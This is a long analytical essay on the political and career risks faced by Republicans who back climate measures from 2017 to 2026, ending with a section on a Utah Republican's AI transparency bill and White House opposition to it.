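By spring 2018 Backer had discussed a conservative environmental agenda with officials at the White House, the Interior Department and the EPA, and 38 of the 50 state College Republican chairs had endorsed his group's vision. In July 2019 the EPA signed a nonbinding agreement to cooperate with the coalition on environmental education. In March 2021 Backer wrote a newspaper article with Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, and two other House members.

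That February he had helped organize a climate summit with 25 Republican members of Congress, according to Fortune's *Benji Backer* (2021). He also claimed that his group was instrumental in creating the Conservative Climate Caucus that June. At the first Republican presidential debate of the 2024 campaign, coalition member Alex Diaz asked the candidates how they would calm young people's fears that conservatives did not care about climate change.

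Some of this access proved useful later. Lee Zeldin, a New York congressman whom the coalition endorsed in 2018, was running the EPA by 2025, when Backer met him to discuss an executive order. The early endorsement is unlikely to have made much difference, but it meant that the two already had a connection.

In exchange, the coalition gave up a policy that would have made pollution more expensive. It backed a 2019 bill to spend nearly $1 billion over five years on research into storing electricity. Better batteries would make wind and solar power more useful, but a company with a working coal plant could keep burning coal. Inglis's tax, by contrast, would have raised the price of coal by more than 80% in its first year.

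### Groups that kept the carbon price

Alexander Posner, a Yale student who described himself as an independent, began building Students for Carbon Dividends in 2017. In February 2018 he invited Kiera O'Brien, a board member of the Harvard Republican Club, to help lead it. The group supported a plan by two former Republican secretaries of state, James Baker and George Shultz, for a carbon tax of $40 a ton, with the revenue returned to the public as equal dividends. O'Brien thought conservation alone was too weak to address climate change. "I love our national parks," she told the Sierra Club, but "there are some things that you can't regulate." She wanted the tax to draw private money into new technology.

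Nineteen college Republican clubs had signed on to her group by early 2019. In January 2019, the American Conservation Coalition published a letter on clean energy signed by 41 state College Republican chairs. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the first is a count of campus clubs and the second is a count of state officers. A chair also took less risk by endorsing clean energy in general than a club did by endorsing a tax.

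Young Conservatives for Carbon Dividends supported the same plan and became a separate nonprofit in 2019. Capital Research Center, a conservative organization that investigates political donors and runs InfluenceWatch, reported in July 2021 that the group had a major booth in a prime spot at CPAC in 2020. The following January, its managing director was still urging congressional Republicans to adopt the dividend plan. Supporting a carbon tax did not keep a youth group out of the party's events, at least if it could pay for a booth. It is harder to imagine McCarthy sharing a byline with that group.

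Michele Combs, a former vice president of the Christian Coalition, took a third approach. She had been recruiting College Republicans through Young Conservatives for Energy Reform since 2012. Her doctor had told her to avoid fish because of mercury, and she learned that coal plants were a large source of it. She presented clean energy as a way to protect the unborn. In 2015 she said a carbon tax "looks good," but her group did not endorse one. Like Backer, she avoided the word "tax," but she also had a religious argument that he did not use.

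### How a youth group can lower career costs

A college sophomore who joins a climate group has no seat, salary or committee post to lose, so the immediate penalty is small. The penalty can grow later, because the same person may apply for a job in a Republican office at 23, and the employer will see the group on the résumé. Joining early helps only if Republicans still consider the group respectable by then. Youth groups therefore have a reason to avoid policies, such as a carbon tax, that their members might later have to explain.

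Members also need others to speak up with them. Inglis watched Utah Republicans stay silent because each one expected to be attacked for speaking first. The 41 state chairs who signed the coalition's letter did not have to go first, and the party could not have punished them without quarreling with most of its student leaders at once. Another chair could look at the list and guess that signing was fairly safe.

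The coalition gives members practice in politics. In the summer of 2019 it brought more than 50 students to Washington to lobby for climate action. It also runs an annual summit that trains 300 students and young professionals, according to the coalition's *Leadership · Team*. Before the 2024 election it worked closely with Young Republican groups, as The New York Sun's *A Young Conservative’s Case for Environmental Activism* reported. Members who help at such events meet the people who hire campaign staff, and do so as fellow Republicans.

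Karly Matthews is an example of how this can become a job. She joined the coalition in 2018 while studying journalism at Temple University, where it bothered her that other conservatives never discussed the environment. By her graduation in 2020 she was its communications director, and in January 2026 she was still the press contact for its announcements. But her career has been inside the coalition, so it resembles the careers of the people republicEn employed.

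There are also signs that the coalition offers a route into the party itself. Chris Barnard, president of the coalition's advocacy arm, sits on the Republican Party's Youth Advisory Council, according to ACC Action's *Building The Future Today*. The coalition's advisers include a presidential speechwriter, a former chairman of the Young Republicans, the conservative scholar Yuval Levin and the investor Joe Lonsdale. A Republican chief of staff reading a job application would recognize some of those names and might worry less about the rest of the résumé.

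These people did well, and the coalition has good reason to publicize their cases. A better test would count the former members who now work in Republican congressional offices, agencies and campaigns, and compare them with similar College Republicans who never joined. Without that comparison, even a high count would prove little, because ambitious students who attend party conferences often get such jobs anyway.

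### Whether young Republicans keep their views

The coalition argues that Republicans will lose the next generation of voters if they ignore the environment. Polls do show an age gap within the party. In a Pew survey that the Sierra Club cited in early 2019, 36 percent of millennial Republicans said human activity was causing most of the warming, twice the share of baby boomers. Forty-seven percent of young Republicans and 27 percent of older ones said the government was doing too little about climate change. The New York Sun reported in 2025 that Generation Z Trump voters were 20 percentage points more likely than older Republicans to call climate change very serious.

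Young Republicans were much less doubtful than older ones, but nearly two-thirds of the millennials in the earlier survey still did not say that humans were mainly responsible. Young Republicans also vote less often in primaries than older people, so a member of Congress worried about a primary has little reason to follow them yet.

"If the younger Republicans are the future of the party," Backer told the Sun, then climate "will be a bigger issue" as they grow up. He was right to add "perhaps," because a poll taken in one year would show the same gap between younger and older Republicans whether or not people keep their opinions. Millennials may have formed their views on climate in school and may hold them for life, or they may grow more doubtful as they take on mortgages and heating bills or spend more time among older Republicans.

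To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same generation the same question repeatedly. The oldest millennials turned 45 in 2026, so enough time has passed to get an answer. The 2025 figures do not provide one because pollsters asked a younger generation a different question.

Even repeated polls could be misleading if people leave the party. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 young Republicans want more action on climate and 60 do not. If 20 of the 40 later become independents out of frustration, support within the party falls from 40 percent to 25 percent (20 of the remaining 80), although nobody has changed their mind. A group that gives such people a reason to stay could affect the party's future even if it persuades no skeptics.

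### Money from liberal foundations

Capital Research Center describes the EcoRight as groups "funded by liberal donors to push their left-wing agenda." Its staff doubt that humans are causing a climate catastrophe and have been hostile to these groups for years, but the grants they cite are real.

| Funder | Recipient | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Foundation | American Conservation Coalition | $100,000 over two years from 2018; $100,000 in 2023 |
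| National Audubon Society | American Conservation Coalition | $10,000 in 2018 |
| Rockefeller Foundation | American Conservation Coalition | $215,000 in 2023, for a meeting of young leaders from several parties |
| Mott Foundation | American Conservation Coalition | $100,000 in 2023; $110,000 in 2024; $250,000 for 2025 to 2027 |
| Hewlett Foundation | Young Conservatives for Energy Reform | $150,000 in 2018 |
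| Town Creek Foundation | republicEn | $698,663 since 2012 |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | republicEn | $150,000 since 2012 |

The figures for republicEn run only to about 2021 and may be far too low, because donors give to George Mason University rather than to republicEn. Capital Research Center suspects that part of a further $2.35 million, which the Sea Change Foundation gave the university to "mitigate climate change," went to Inglis's work, though it concedes that this is uncertain. Mott Foundation's *General Purposes* lists the largest recent grant to the American Conservation Coalition.

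Money from liberal donors mattered most to the coalition at the start. Half of the first Hewlett grant equaled a third of what the coalition's campus charity received in 2018. By 2024, the Mott grant was about 2 percent of the charity's revenue. But the law does not require the coalition to name its donors, so liberal donors may have given more than the known grants.

The coalition's best reply to the charge that donors chose its policies is its opposition to a carbon tax. It came out against the tax in August 2019, while the first Hewlett grant was still running, and Hewlett gave again in 2023. Capital Research Center itself said that the coalition's opposition to carbon taxes "deserves recognition." The foundations were probably paying instead for conservatives who would tell other conservatives that warming is real, but Backer already believed it was before any foundation paid him, and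 he drew no salary from the coalition in 2018.

Other groups have defended taking the money. Conservatives for Clean Energy, founded by two Republican consultants, said in 2017 that it would accept help from anyone who saw the economic benefits of clean energy.

Finding a conservative donor does not end the suspicion, as Inhofe's attack on Jay Faison showed. Faison's organization, ClearPath, opposed carbon taxes, backed only Republicans and said its money came from him alone. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, still called its people "infiltrators." Critics like Ebell objected to the cause as well as the funding.

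The accusation can still hurt an individual. Anyone screening an applicant can find the coalition's grants from liberal donors on InfluenceWatch in a minute. A junior employee who did not choose those donors, and may not know who they are, will have to answer for them in an interview.

### Whether the coalition excuses delay

Backer's critics on the left think he gives Republicans a way to look concerned while emissions continue. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so a ton released this year keeps warming the planet long after a better technology arrives. A politician who can point to a tree-planting bill and a photograph with young conservatives may also feel less pressure to vote for anything stronger. When Backer attended a conference at Berkeley in 2018, half the room walked out just before a panel of conservatives on climate change.

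The most concrete dispute is over natural gas. Power plants emit far less carbon dioxide when they burn gas instead of coal, but gas wells and pipelines leak methane, which also warms the planet. Divya Jain, a student who helped lead an environmental group at Pennsylvania State University, told the Inquirer that it was "absolutely great" that the coalition accepted climate change, but she disagreed with its support for gas.

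Backer replied in his testimony that developing countries cannot afford to copy expensive American policies and that new technology is easier to export to them than regulation. Because the United States produced only about 15 percent of the world's emissions, an invention that other countries wanted could do more than a law that cut emissions at home. This is a fair argument for funding research, but it does not show that the country should do without a carbon price, which would give companies another reason to invent.

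He can reply more convincingly on political grounds that the coalition delayed very little, because a Republican who declined its modest proposals was far more likely to do nothing than to support a carbon tax. No House Republican had voted against the 2016 resolution condemning such a tax. This reply is weaker when Republicans already in power want the coalition's approval and give it something other than emissions cuts, as happened in 2025.

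### Backer and the coalition under the second Trump administration

Backer called himself a "Never Trump" conservative in 2020, but he later helped write Trump's July 2025 executive order "Make America Beautiful Again," which set up a commission to protect public lands, wildlife and drinking water. He had pitched it to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and to Zeldin by talking about the outdoor recreation industry, clean air and the cost of wildfires. His earlier opposition to Trump evidently did not disqualify him, although he was asking for a conservation order rather than a senior job.

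The order did little about carbon dioxide. In autumn 2025 the administration opened 13.1 million acres of federal land to coal leasing and offered $625 million to restart or modernize coal plants. Backer objected that the country could not put energy development ahead of nature. The priorities the commission presented in 2026 included cutting red tape "driven by climate extremists," according to EIN Presswire's *President Trump’s Make America Beautiful Again Commission Launches Strategy to Champion Conservation*.

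Even conservation may have had limited appeal inside the White House. In *Trump 47 and The Missing Piece* (Eno, 2026), a conservationist and Trump donor wrote that a close adviser to the president told him in February that the inner circle "does not think conservation plays to the base." The remark is secondhand and the adviser is unnamed, but Eno supports Trump and had little reason to invent it.

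By then Backer no longer ran the coalition. In 2023 he handed it over to Danielle Butcher, now Danielle Franz, who became chief executive, and Chris Barnard, who became president. In 2025 he started Nature Is Nonpartisan, which presents conservation as a cause for both parties. In Resources for the Future's *Benji Backer Wants to Make Nature Nonpartisan*, he said that good policy would mix "top down, bottom up, and corporate" efforts. By September 2026 his organization was called United by Nature, originally the name of a campaign he was planning.

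That month he published *Trump’s Attacks on the Environment Are Out of Touch With America* (Backer, 2026) in TIME, arguing that limited government does not mean "choosing polluters over citizens." He has also criticized the other side, attacking the Paris climate agreement and the electric-vehicle mandate in an earlier article for Fox News.

The TIME article gives Backer's view, not the coalition's. Franz and Barnard described the same period as a success, and after reaching 100,000 members the coalition wrote, "We shaped culture and policy followed." They also had more to lose than Backer by attacking the president. Barnard sat on a Republican Party council, and the coalition's younger members would still be looking for work in Republican offices.

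## What happened to Republicans in Congress who backed climate measures after 2017

A student hoping to work in a Republican congressional office could also look at how members fared when they took up climate after Trump became president. Some sponsored a carbon tax and others joined a caucus that required very little of them, so they did not all face the same risk.

### Curbelo's carbon tax

In July 2018 the House again passed a resolution condemning carbon taxes, by 229 votes to 180. Seven Democrats voted for it and six Republicans voted against it, according to Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes for Scalise Resolution Opposing Carbon Taxes*. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Resolution vote shows Republican shift on carbon taxes* contrasted this with 2016, when no Republican opposed the same resolution. The group had reason to welcome any movement, but the six were fewer than one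 in thirty of the Republicans who voted.

Representative Carlos Curbelo of Florida, one of the six, introduced a carbon tax bill four days later. E&E News' *Curbelo rolls out carbon tax plan to deep skepticism* called it the first Republican carbon pricing bill in nearly a decade and "a rare political risk." The tax would have started at $24 a ton in 2020, with 70 percent of the revenue going to the federal highway fund. In exchange, the bill would have repealed the federal taxes on gasoline and diesel (Majkut 2018, *Legislative Analysis*, Niskanen Center).

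At $24 a ton, Curbelo's carbon tax would have added about 21 cents to a gallon of gasoline, and repealing the gasoline tax would have removed about 18 cents, so drivers would have paid roughly 3 cents more per gallon. Most of the new burden would have fallen on factories and on electricity from coal and natural gas, which the gasoline tax does not cover. Unlike Inglis's tax, Curbelo's would have raised far more than the taxes it replaced. He would have spent most of the revenue on roads and bridges, so he could not claim that the government would stay the same size.

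Conservative groups condemned the carbon tax bill, and environmental groups gave it only faint praise. The American Energy Alliance, which opposes carbon taxes, had already named the six Republicans. Its president said in *AEA Comments on Crucial House Vote Condemning a Carbon Tax* that members who fail to protect taxpayers from such policies "deserve to hear from their constituents." Curbelo told reporters that support among Republicans was small but growing, though Morgan (2018), in *Republican introduces bill calling for carbon tax*, judged the bill sure to fail.

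Republican voters in Curbelo's district could have punished him in the August primary five weeks later, but he won more than four-fifths of the vote against a little-known opponent.

| Republican who opposed the 2018 resolution | Next elections or exit | Apparent reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos Curbelo, Florida | Lost to a Democrat in 2018 | A district that Hillary Clinton had carried by 16 points, in a bad year for Republicans |
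| Mia Love, Utah | Lost to a Democrat in 2018 by fewer than 700 votes | A competitive district in the same bad year |
| Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, Florida | Did not run in 2018 | Had announced her retirement in 2017 |
| Francis Rooney, Florida | Won in 2018, did not run in 2020 | Announced his retirement a day after declining to rule out impeaching Trump |
| Trey Hollingsworth, Indiana | Won in 2018 and 2020, did not run in 2022 | Had campaigned on term limits |
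| Brian Fitzpatrick, Pennsylvania | Won four more elections, then lost to a Democrat in 2026 | A competitive district in another bad year |

None of the six lost a primary. Fitzpatrick cosponsored Curbelo's bill, later introduced his own carbon tax, and beat primary challengers from the right in 2020, 2022 and 2024. These cases, along with those of the eight Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey, suggest that Republicans in moderate districts could support a carbon price and be renominated.

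Rooney and Hollingsworth represented safe seats, so their experience is more relevant to a district like Inglis's. Hollingsworth won again in 2020, but he had only voted against a resolution with no legal force. Rooney cosponsored Curbelo's bill and sponsored carbon tax bills in 2019, but he left before primary voters could judge him for the 2019 bills. So nobody in a safe seat has repeated what Inglis did and then sought reelection from the same voters.

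### Losing to a Democrat

Curbelo also co-founded the Climate Solutions Caucus in 2016 with Ted Deutch, a Florida Democrat. Members joined in pairs, one from each party. According to Sierra Club's *A Bipartisan Caucus Aims to Propel Congress Forward on Climate Change*, the caucus heard from energy companies, tourism groups and former officials, and arranged staff trips to a renewable energy laboratory and a naval base. Steve Valk of Citizens' Climate Lobby, which recruited members for the caucus, called joining a Republican's first step toward leading on climate change.

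Most Republicans went no further than that first step. By July 2018 the caucus had about 40 Republican members, but only four voted against the resolution on carbon taxes. The resolution would have failed if two-thirds had voted against it, according to ThinkProgress' *Carbon tax vote was a big test for the House climate caucus*. One of the Republican members, Matt Gaetz of Florida, had introduced a bill to abolish the EPA. The climate activist R.L. Miller accused the caucus of greenwashing, or giving politicians a green reputation they had not earned, according to Mother Jones' *Republicans Are Finally Talking About a Carbon Tax* (2018).

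Democrats gained 40 House seats that November, and defeats and retirements removed roughly half of the caucus's Republicans. The defeated members lost to Democrats, and hardly any voters switch from a Republican to a Democrat because the Republican is too concerned about climate change. The day after the election, Trump mocked Curbelo and Love and said they had lost because they kept their distance from him. Still, a Republican colleague could easily have read the losses as a second warning about climate.

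Members of a climate caucus can lose their seats more often than their colleagues even if their climate positions have no effect on votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party has 40 members in swing seats and 160 in safe seats, and that 30 from each group join the caucus. A bad election then defeats half of the swing-seat members, whether or not they joined, and none of the others. The caucus loses 15 of its 60 members, or 25 percent, while the rest of the party loses 5 of 140, or less than 4 percent. Caucus members are about seven times as likely to lose because a larger share of them hold swing seats.

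Losing to a Democrat also probably hurts a member's aides less than losing to a conservative. Republicans are unlikely to blame an aide because a Democrat won a Florida district Clinton had carried, but after a primary defeat like Inglis's, other offices may see the aide as part of what voters rejected.

### The Conservative Climate Caucus

In June 2021 John Curtis of Utah started a climate caucus for House Republicans only. The Salt Lake Tribune's *What the new Conservative Climate Caucus believes* (2021) counted 52 members at the launch, and Curtis soon announced more than 60. Membership reached 85 by 2024, according to the caucus's *CCC Announces New Chair*. That was nearly two-fifths of the party's House members, far too many to have all come from swing seats.

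Republicans who join the Conservative Climate Caucus endorse a short list of beliefs. These include that the climate is changing and decades of global industry have contributed, that fossil fuels "can and should be a major part of the global solution," and that the aim is to reduce emissions without reducing "energy choices." In an information sheet, the caucus describes briefings, trips and introductions to companies and think tanks, and promises to bring Republicans together to fight "radical progressive climate proposals." Members do not have to support any bill or emissions target.

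By 2021 dozens of Republicans were willing to publicly endorse a milder version of what Inglis had called his heresy. They did not have to say how much of the warming humans had caused, and they could answer accusations of changing sides by pointing to their promise to fight Democratic proposals. Many of them came from districts where they could lose their seats only in a primary, so the political penalty for making that statement had evidently fallen.

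The party also continued to promote people who had been active in the caucus. Tim Walberg of Michigan and Lori Chavez-DeRemer of Oregon became vice chairs of the caucus in January 2024 (Conservative Climate Caucus, 2024). Chavez-DeRemer lost her swing seat that November, and Trump then made her secretary of labor. Walberg became chairman of the House education committee. Neither job had anything to do with climate, so the people who chose them may not have cared about the caucus, which would be good news for a young staffer worried about career costs.

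### Curtis's 2024 Senate primary

Curtis ran for the Senate in 2024, when Mitt Romney retired. He had campaigned on climate in 2020 and attended three United Nations climate conferences in a row, according to Sierra Club's *John Curtis, a Utah Republican, Wants to Make Climate Change a Bipartisan*. His opponents almost certainly knew about this record.

At the state party convention in April, about 70 percent of delegates in the final round voted for Trent Staggs, a mayor whom Trump had endorsed. Curtis had collected enough signatures to appear on the primary ballot anyway. He won the four-way primary in June with about 49 percent of the vote, and Staggs received about a third.

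Convention activists rejected Curtis heavily, but primary voters, a much larger group, gave him a comfortable win. The difference matters for judging the risk because members and their aides hear from the activists more often than from other Republicans. Utah is unusual, though, since its Republicans had elected Romney, who was often at odds with Trump.

Curtis kept talking about climate in the general election, in terms chosen for conservatives. He told reporters after an October debate that the left would say "you're not serious about it," according to Utah Foundation's *Will John Curtis climate ideas take a back seat*. Climate probably had little effect on the primary, since Curtis was a sitting congressman running for an open seat against lesser-known opponents. But his win shows that a Republican can found a climate caucus and still win a statewide primary, even when Trump supports someone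 else. A Republican who had founded a caucus for a carbon tax might have done much worse.

### The 2025 vote on clean-energy tax credits

If joining a climate caucus is safe because members have to do little, the caucus may also achieve little. The caucus was tested in 2025, when Republicans wrote a large tax bill that Trump named the One Big Beautiful Bill. The bill cut back the tax credits for wind, solar and electric vehicles in the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 climate law.

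*Conservative climate movement faces a blue wave wipeout* (Davidson and Cama, 2026) reports that 21 House Republicans had asked to keep clean-energy credits. The House nevertheless passed the final bill that July, by 218 votes to 214. Only two Republicans, Fitzpatrick and Thomas Massie of Kentucky, voted against it, and Massie objected because of the national debt. At most two of the 21 therefore opposed the bill in the end, and nearly every member of the Conservative Climate Caucus voted for it. If two more Republicans had voted against it, the bill would have failed on a tie.

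The vice president had to break a tie in the Senate, so Curtis could have stopped the bill by himself. In April he and three other Republican senators had signed a letter warning against full repeal, but he voted for the bill in July. By then senators had softened it, giving wind and solar developers more time to start building and keeping credits for nuclear power and batteries into the 2030s. Curtis and his allies can claim some responsibility for those changes, although senators who didn't belong to any climate group had also pushed for them.

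Voting to save the credits also meant voting against tax cuts and the president. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had signed the same letter, opposed the bill, mainly because of its cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Trump said he would look for someone to run against Tillis, who announced the next day that he would not seek another term. His case suggests that a Republican could object to repeal in a letter fairly safely but took a serious risk by voting against the bill.

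The caucus's leaders became quieter afterward. Representative Jen Kiggans of Virginia, a vice chair, had worked to protect an offshore wind project near Virginia Beach from the Trump administration. Davidson and Cama reported that she did not mention the project when the House Speaker visited her there in August 2026. Another vice chair, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, publicized an "Energy Champion" award from the American Energy Alliance, the group that had condemned the six Republicans in 2018.

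### Lee Zeldin at the EPA

Lee Zeldin belonged to both climate caucuses as a congressman from Long Island. In 2018 he was not among the six Republicans who opposed the resolution on carbon taxes. Trump chose him to run the EPA after the 2024 election, and the Senate confirmed him in January 2025.

Two months later, Zeldin announced the largest set of deregulatory actions in the agency's history and said it was driving a dagger into the heart of "the climate change religion." By the 2026 midterms, the administration had eliminated climate rules for power plants and motor vehicles, according to Grist's *What a historic ‘blue wave’ midterm means for climate action*.

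Zeldin's caucus membership did not disqualify him for one of the most important environmental jobs in the government. But it also did not predict what he would do there, and the White House may have judged correctly that it meant little. A Republican who had voted for a carbon tax would have been a much harder test of whether the party forgives support for climate measures. Advocates who count caucus members as allies should also notice that members gave up nothing by joining and could drop the position when they wanted something else.

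### Bill Cassidy and the danger of blaming climate

Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana sponsored the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, which would have put a tariff on imported goods, such as steel, whose makers pollute more than American ones. Like Inglis's bill, it included a charge on imports, but it left out the domestic carbon tax.

Cassidy lost his primary in May 2026 with 25 percent of the vote. Representative Julia Letlow, whom Trump had endorsed, took 45 percent, and State Treasurer John Fleming took 28 percent (Jewish Insider, *Sen. Bill Cassidy defeated by Trump-endorsed challenger in Louisiana Senate primary*, 2026). Cassidy was the first elected senator to lose renomination since 2012 (Reuters, *Republican Senator Cassidy loses re-election to Trump retribution campaign*, 2026). Richard Lugar, the senator who lost in 2012, had also taken an interest in climate, so a list of "Republicans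 who backed climate action and lost their primaries" could easily include both men.

Cassidy's defeat does not belong on such a list. He had voted to convict Trump in 2021, and Trump called him "a disloyal disaster" on the morning of the primary. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bill Cassidy ousted in Louisiana GOP primary* (2026) also described his clashes with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. over vaccines and his complaint that new primary rules had confused his supporters. One voter said she chose Letlow solely because of Trump's endorsement.

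Lindsey Graham sponsored the pollution tariff with Cassidy. Trump endorsed Graham for reelection in 2025, around the time the two senators reintroduced the bill. If Trump had objected to the tariff, he would have had as much reason to oppose Graham as Cassidy. Unlike Cassidy, Graham had voted to acquit Trump in his 2021 impeachment trial.

Cassidy had won nearly 60 percent in 2020, a few months before the impeachment vote. Inglis had offended voters in several ways between his last two primaries, but the president himself singled out Cassidy's impeachment vote and criticized him for it for five years.

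### The November 2026 elections

By November 12, 2026, Democrats had taken 44 House seats and eight Senate seats from Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Key midterm election results* (2026). The leaders of the Conservative Climate Caucus did badly.

Its chair, Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, lost to Christina Bohannan, a Democrat she had beaten by fewer than 800 votes in 2024. CBS News' *Democrat Christina Bohannan unseats Iowa GOP Rep. Mariannette Miller-Meeks in third matchup* pointed to tariffs and the war with Iran, which had raised fertilizer and diesel prices in a farming state. Kiggans lost to Elaine Luria, the Democrat she had unseated in 2022. A third vice chair, Buddy Carter of Georgia, had given up his House seat to run for the Senate seat held by Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, who kept it.

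Ciscomani lost too. His vote for the 2025 tax bill was a central issue in the race because the bill also cut Medicaid and food assistance, according to KJZZ's *Mendoza ousts Ciscomani in Arizona’s CD6, expanding the Democratic majority in Congress* (2026). In a swing seat, the vote that kept a member in good standing with the party could become the main criticism of them in the general election.

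Fitzpatrick supported an early version of the bill but voted against the final one, and he still lost his seat in 2026. He lost by more than five points, after winning by 13 in 2024. WHYY's *Blue wave in Bucks* (2026) attributed the result to the cost of living, anger at Trump and an unusually bitter campaign. Supporting a carbon price had not stopped him from holding the seat for ten years, but his independence was not enough to keep it in a bad enough year for Republicans.

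Alex Flint, who runs a conservative group that favors carbon pricing, told Davidson and Cama before the election that such members would lose "because it's a wave election," not because of climate. Curtis gave the same explanation in KSL's *Conservative climate group faces a midterm reckoning* (2026), saying members in vulnerable seats are more likely to talk about climate. Both men want to recruit more Republicans, so they have reason to say this, but the results mostly support them. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, a former chairman of the hard-line House Freedom Caucus, lost the same night. Candidates seldom mentioned climate by name in their campaigns, according to Truthout's *Activists Hope Midterm Wins Set the Stage for Renewed Energy and Climate*.

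Before the election, 11 of the caucus's 66 members, or one in six, were in close races. Democrats went on to take about one in five of all Republican House seats. The two figures aren't directly comparable because some members lost races that nobody had expected to be close, but they provide no evidence that the caucus was in more danger than the rest of the party.

Another 15 members were already leaving because they had retired, lost primaries or run for other offices. The lost primaries would be the best evidence that voters punished members for supporting climate action, but each would need the same scrutiny as Cassidy's.

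Curbelo expects Republicans who survive in competitive districts to become more open to clean energy. Curtis thinks new members are easier to persuade than those who have spent years calling climate change a hoax. But the caucus now has to replace Miller-Meeks, Kiggans and Ciscomani, and most of the remaining candidates hold safer seats. Compared with those three, a new chair from a safer seat would face less risk of losing to a Democrat and more risk of losing a primary.

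## The political risks for Republicans who work on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Republican officials disagree about AI regulation more openly than they did about carbon taxes. In 2026 Republican governors and legislators in several states wanted safety rules for AI companies, while a Republican White House worked to block those rules. A Republican who sided with the states could expect opposition from the president's staff and perhaps from a super PAC funded by AI investors. Staff and researchers had more reason to worry that they would be denied jobs in the administration or at a conservative think tank because of who had funded their earlier work.

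### Doug Fiefia's bill

Doug Fiefia managed a team at Google that helped companies use one of its early AI models. He told AP the work convinced him that big technology companies put money ahead of people. He entered the Utah House as a Republican in January 2025 and introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, a year later.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) covered companies that had used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take almost four months to do that many. Most of the bill's duties applied only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

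Each large company would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covered only harm that resulted from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

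Before releasing a new model, the company would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators had taken part. It would have had to report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days and, if someone was in imminent danger, tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. It would also have had to send the office a report every three months on the risks of the models it used internally. A company whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would have needed a second plan for protecting children.

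Companies would have chosen their own thresholds and safeguards. The bill required no license and set no minimum safety level for models. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been 0.2 percent of that revenue. Employees punished for reporting dangers could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay, according to Better Utah, a group that tracks state bills.

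### The White House memo

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 on January 27 by eight votes to none (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The memo says the administration is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda."

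The memo gave no legal reason and suggested no changes. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), White House officials had already spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and one official said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

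The bill never left the House, according to the legislature's actions listed in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports instead that it died in the Senate. House members "circled" the bill, or set it aside, on February 5. It went to the Rules Committee on March 3, and three days later the House filed it with the bills that had not passed. The confusion may come from Fiefia's other AI bill that year, HB 438, on companion chatbots, which passed the House 68 to 1 and failed in the Senate 12 to 15 (PRIA, 2026).

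The dates also complicate the claim that the memo killed HB 286. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* says the memo came days before the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, but the legislative record shows it came a week afterward, so it cannot have caused the first delay. The earlier conversations with Fiefia might have caused it, since they began at about the time the House stopped work on the bill.

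The memo may still be why the House never returned to the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, said the memo had caused enough confusion to doom it. But some Utah Republicans had their own objections. State Senator Dan McCay told AP that the bill went well beyond child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business."

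### Fiefia's primary

Fiefia was running against McCay for the state Senate at the time. He beat McCay by 69.5 to 30.5 percent on June 23 and won the seat in November.

The two men disagreed about HB 286, and Fiefia spoke openly about the subject. AP reported that he opened a backyard meeting of a dozen Republican activists with AI, before the group discussed water supplies and immigration fraud. "I know it sounds like 'Doug, this is all you talk about,'" he said. When someone asked about defying the administration, he replied that he agreed with much of what Trump said on taxes but disagreed with him on this. He thought it was especially important to defend states' rights when a fellow Republican held the White House.

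Even so, AI may have had little to do with the result. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, explained the race in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* without mentioning AI. Some voters resented McCay's part in designing a new state flag. Fiefia already represented some of the same area in the House, where he was popular, and Cann thought voters may have wanted a change. Cann did say that in another primary that night, Senate President Stuart Adams would almost certainly have had an easy race without the dispute over a huge data center project. Anger at a local building project does not imply support for rules on catastrophic risk, though both may draw on distrust of the same companies.

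Fiefia won by nearly the same margin that Bob Inglis had lost by 16 years earlier. In both races, voters probably cared more about other things than the policy that drew national attention. The bank bailout hurt Inglis more than his carbon tax did, and local people attributed Fiefia's win to a flag and his popularity. However, Inglis was defending a long record in a year when voters were angry, while Fiefia was challenging McCay, who had the record to defend.

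The two policies would also have affected voters differently. Inglis's tax would have made gasoline and electricity more expensive for his constituents. HB 286 would have meant more paperwork for a few very large companies, and parents could see a benefit in it. Fiefia often told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself.

Fiefia's win shows that a Republican could publicly defy the White House on AI and still win a primary easily, at least in a Utah legislative district. It does not show how a candidate would do if Trump campaigned against him over AI. Few voters would see a one-sentence memo to legislators, but any Louisiana Republican could hear that Trump had endorsed Bill Cassidy's challenger.

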